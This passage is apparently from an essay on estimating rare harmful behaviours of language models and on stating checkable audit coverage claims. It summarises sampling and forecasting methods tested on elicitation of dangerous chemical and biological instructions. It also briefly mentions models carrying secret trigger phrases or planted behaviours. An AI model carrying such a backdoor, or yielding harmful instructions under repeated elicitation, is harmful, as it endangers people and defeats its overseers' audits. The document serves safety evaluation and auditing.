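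Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the behaviour common, then corrects for the change. For example, the target token might appear 10% of the time under the new distribution, on inputs that are each 100,000 times as likely as they were under the original. The token's original probability is then 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find inputs that favour the target.

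Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model would produce a target token without needing to find an input that makes it do so. The better of its two versions splits each of the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,000 activations into over four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

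Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling relies on finding examples of the behaviour, so it can fail when they are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code for its input). Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model with a secret trigger phrase could pose the same problem, so methods that don't rely on finding an example would be valuable if they became more accurate.

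In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton's comparison adjusts the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without an adjustment, importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method splits a rare event into more probable steps. For instance, a one-in-a-million event can become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, copies them and varies the copies.

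On small models, this method was usually more accurate than activation extrapolation when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer extrapolation for that reason.

These experiments are far from real misuse, since a dangerous answer is rarely one token and real prompts aren't strings of independently chosen tokens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude models with more realistic requests. It starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to the query shows the behaviour. A query that has failed to produce the behaviour a hundred times may still have a probability of one in a thousand, and knowing that probability is more informative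 than knowing only that every attempt failed.

Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries, −log p often falls as a power of the number of queries. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the best query in 100 has p = e^(−16), about one in 9 million, and the best in 1,000 has p = e^(−8), about one in 3,000. −log p has halved, from 16 to 8. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the best query in 100,000 will have p = e^(−2), or 14%, even though a test with 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure.

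The method was tested on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With 900 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries. Over a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

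This is the most practical of the methods, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and most of the forecasts concern the probability of one specific sentence. The evidence for arbitrary harmful answers comes from a smaller experiment. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's refusals. The method can forecast only behaviour that someone has thought to define, whereas Good–Turing can indicate that there is behaviour nobody has imagined but can't identify it.

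### The lesson of neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. The idea was that tests that exercise more of the network should expose more of its faults.

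Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* When they generated test inputs to increase neuron coverage, the inputs found fewer defects and looked less natural.

Tests with full coverage activate every neuron but can still miss a fault. Suppose a network fails only when two particular neurons are active together. If one test activates only the first neuron and another activates only the second, they cover both neurons without revealing the fault.

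Counting latents instead of neurons would not solve this. A set of tests could activate 99% of a dictionary's live latents, but so could a large sample of ordinary text, because live latents are those that fire on some sample of text. The score would be high even if nobody had looked at the model's responses. Counting triples of latents would come closer to the rules that determine behaviour, but most triples will never appear in any sample. Before anyone relies on such a score, they need evidence that tests with higher scores find more of the failures that people later encounter.

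### What a coverage claim must state

The figures from the example would support a narrower claim than "the audit covered 96% of the model's behaviour", which nobody can check. A checkable version might say that the researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from one month's use of a particular version of the model, with no more than one from each user, and sorted the model's first responses into types by a published rule. It would also give their estimate that 4% of further first responses from the same month would belong to types missing from their catalogue.

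This claim specifies the population (first responses in that month's conversations), the unit (a type under the published rule) and the sampling method (random conversations, one per user). Changing any of these changes the percentage. It should also include how often two people, or two runs of the sorting program, assign the same response to the same type, because disagreements create false new types.

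If the estimate is right, about 400 of another 10,000 conversations drawn from the same month should show a new type. Allowing for chance in both samples, a result between about 340 and 460 would be consistent with the estimate. A result of 900 would mean something was wrong, perhaps that the draws were not independent or that the sorting rule had drifted. Repeating the test on the following month's conversations would show how quickly the estimate goes out of date.

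A catalogue can contain every type of response without showing when each one occurs, so a team that claims to have mapped the model's dispositions should test whether it can predict what the model will do. The team should write down its predictions for held-out contexts, then run the model and count the errors. It should compare its error rate with that of a simple baseline, because if the model answers 95% of requests normally, always predicting a normal answer will be wrong only 5% of the time.

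The choice of held-out contexts matters as much as their number, because randomly chosen ones will mostly resemble contexts the team has already studied. To test whether its rules carry over, the team could leave out every conversation that combines two familiar conditions, such as a medical system prompt and a request in French, and then predict the model's behaviour in those conversations. It could also try its methods on models in which somebody else has planted behaviours. The team should report the error rate for each test separately when it states its claim.
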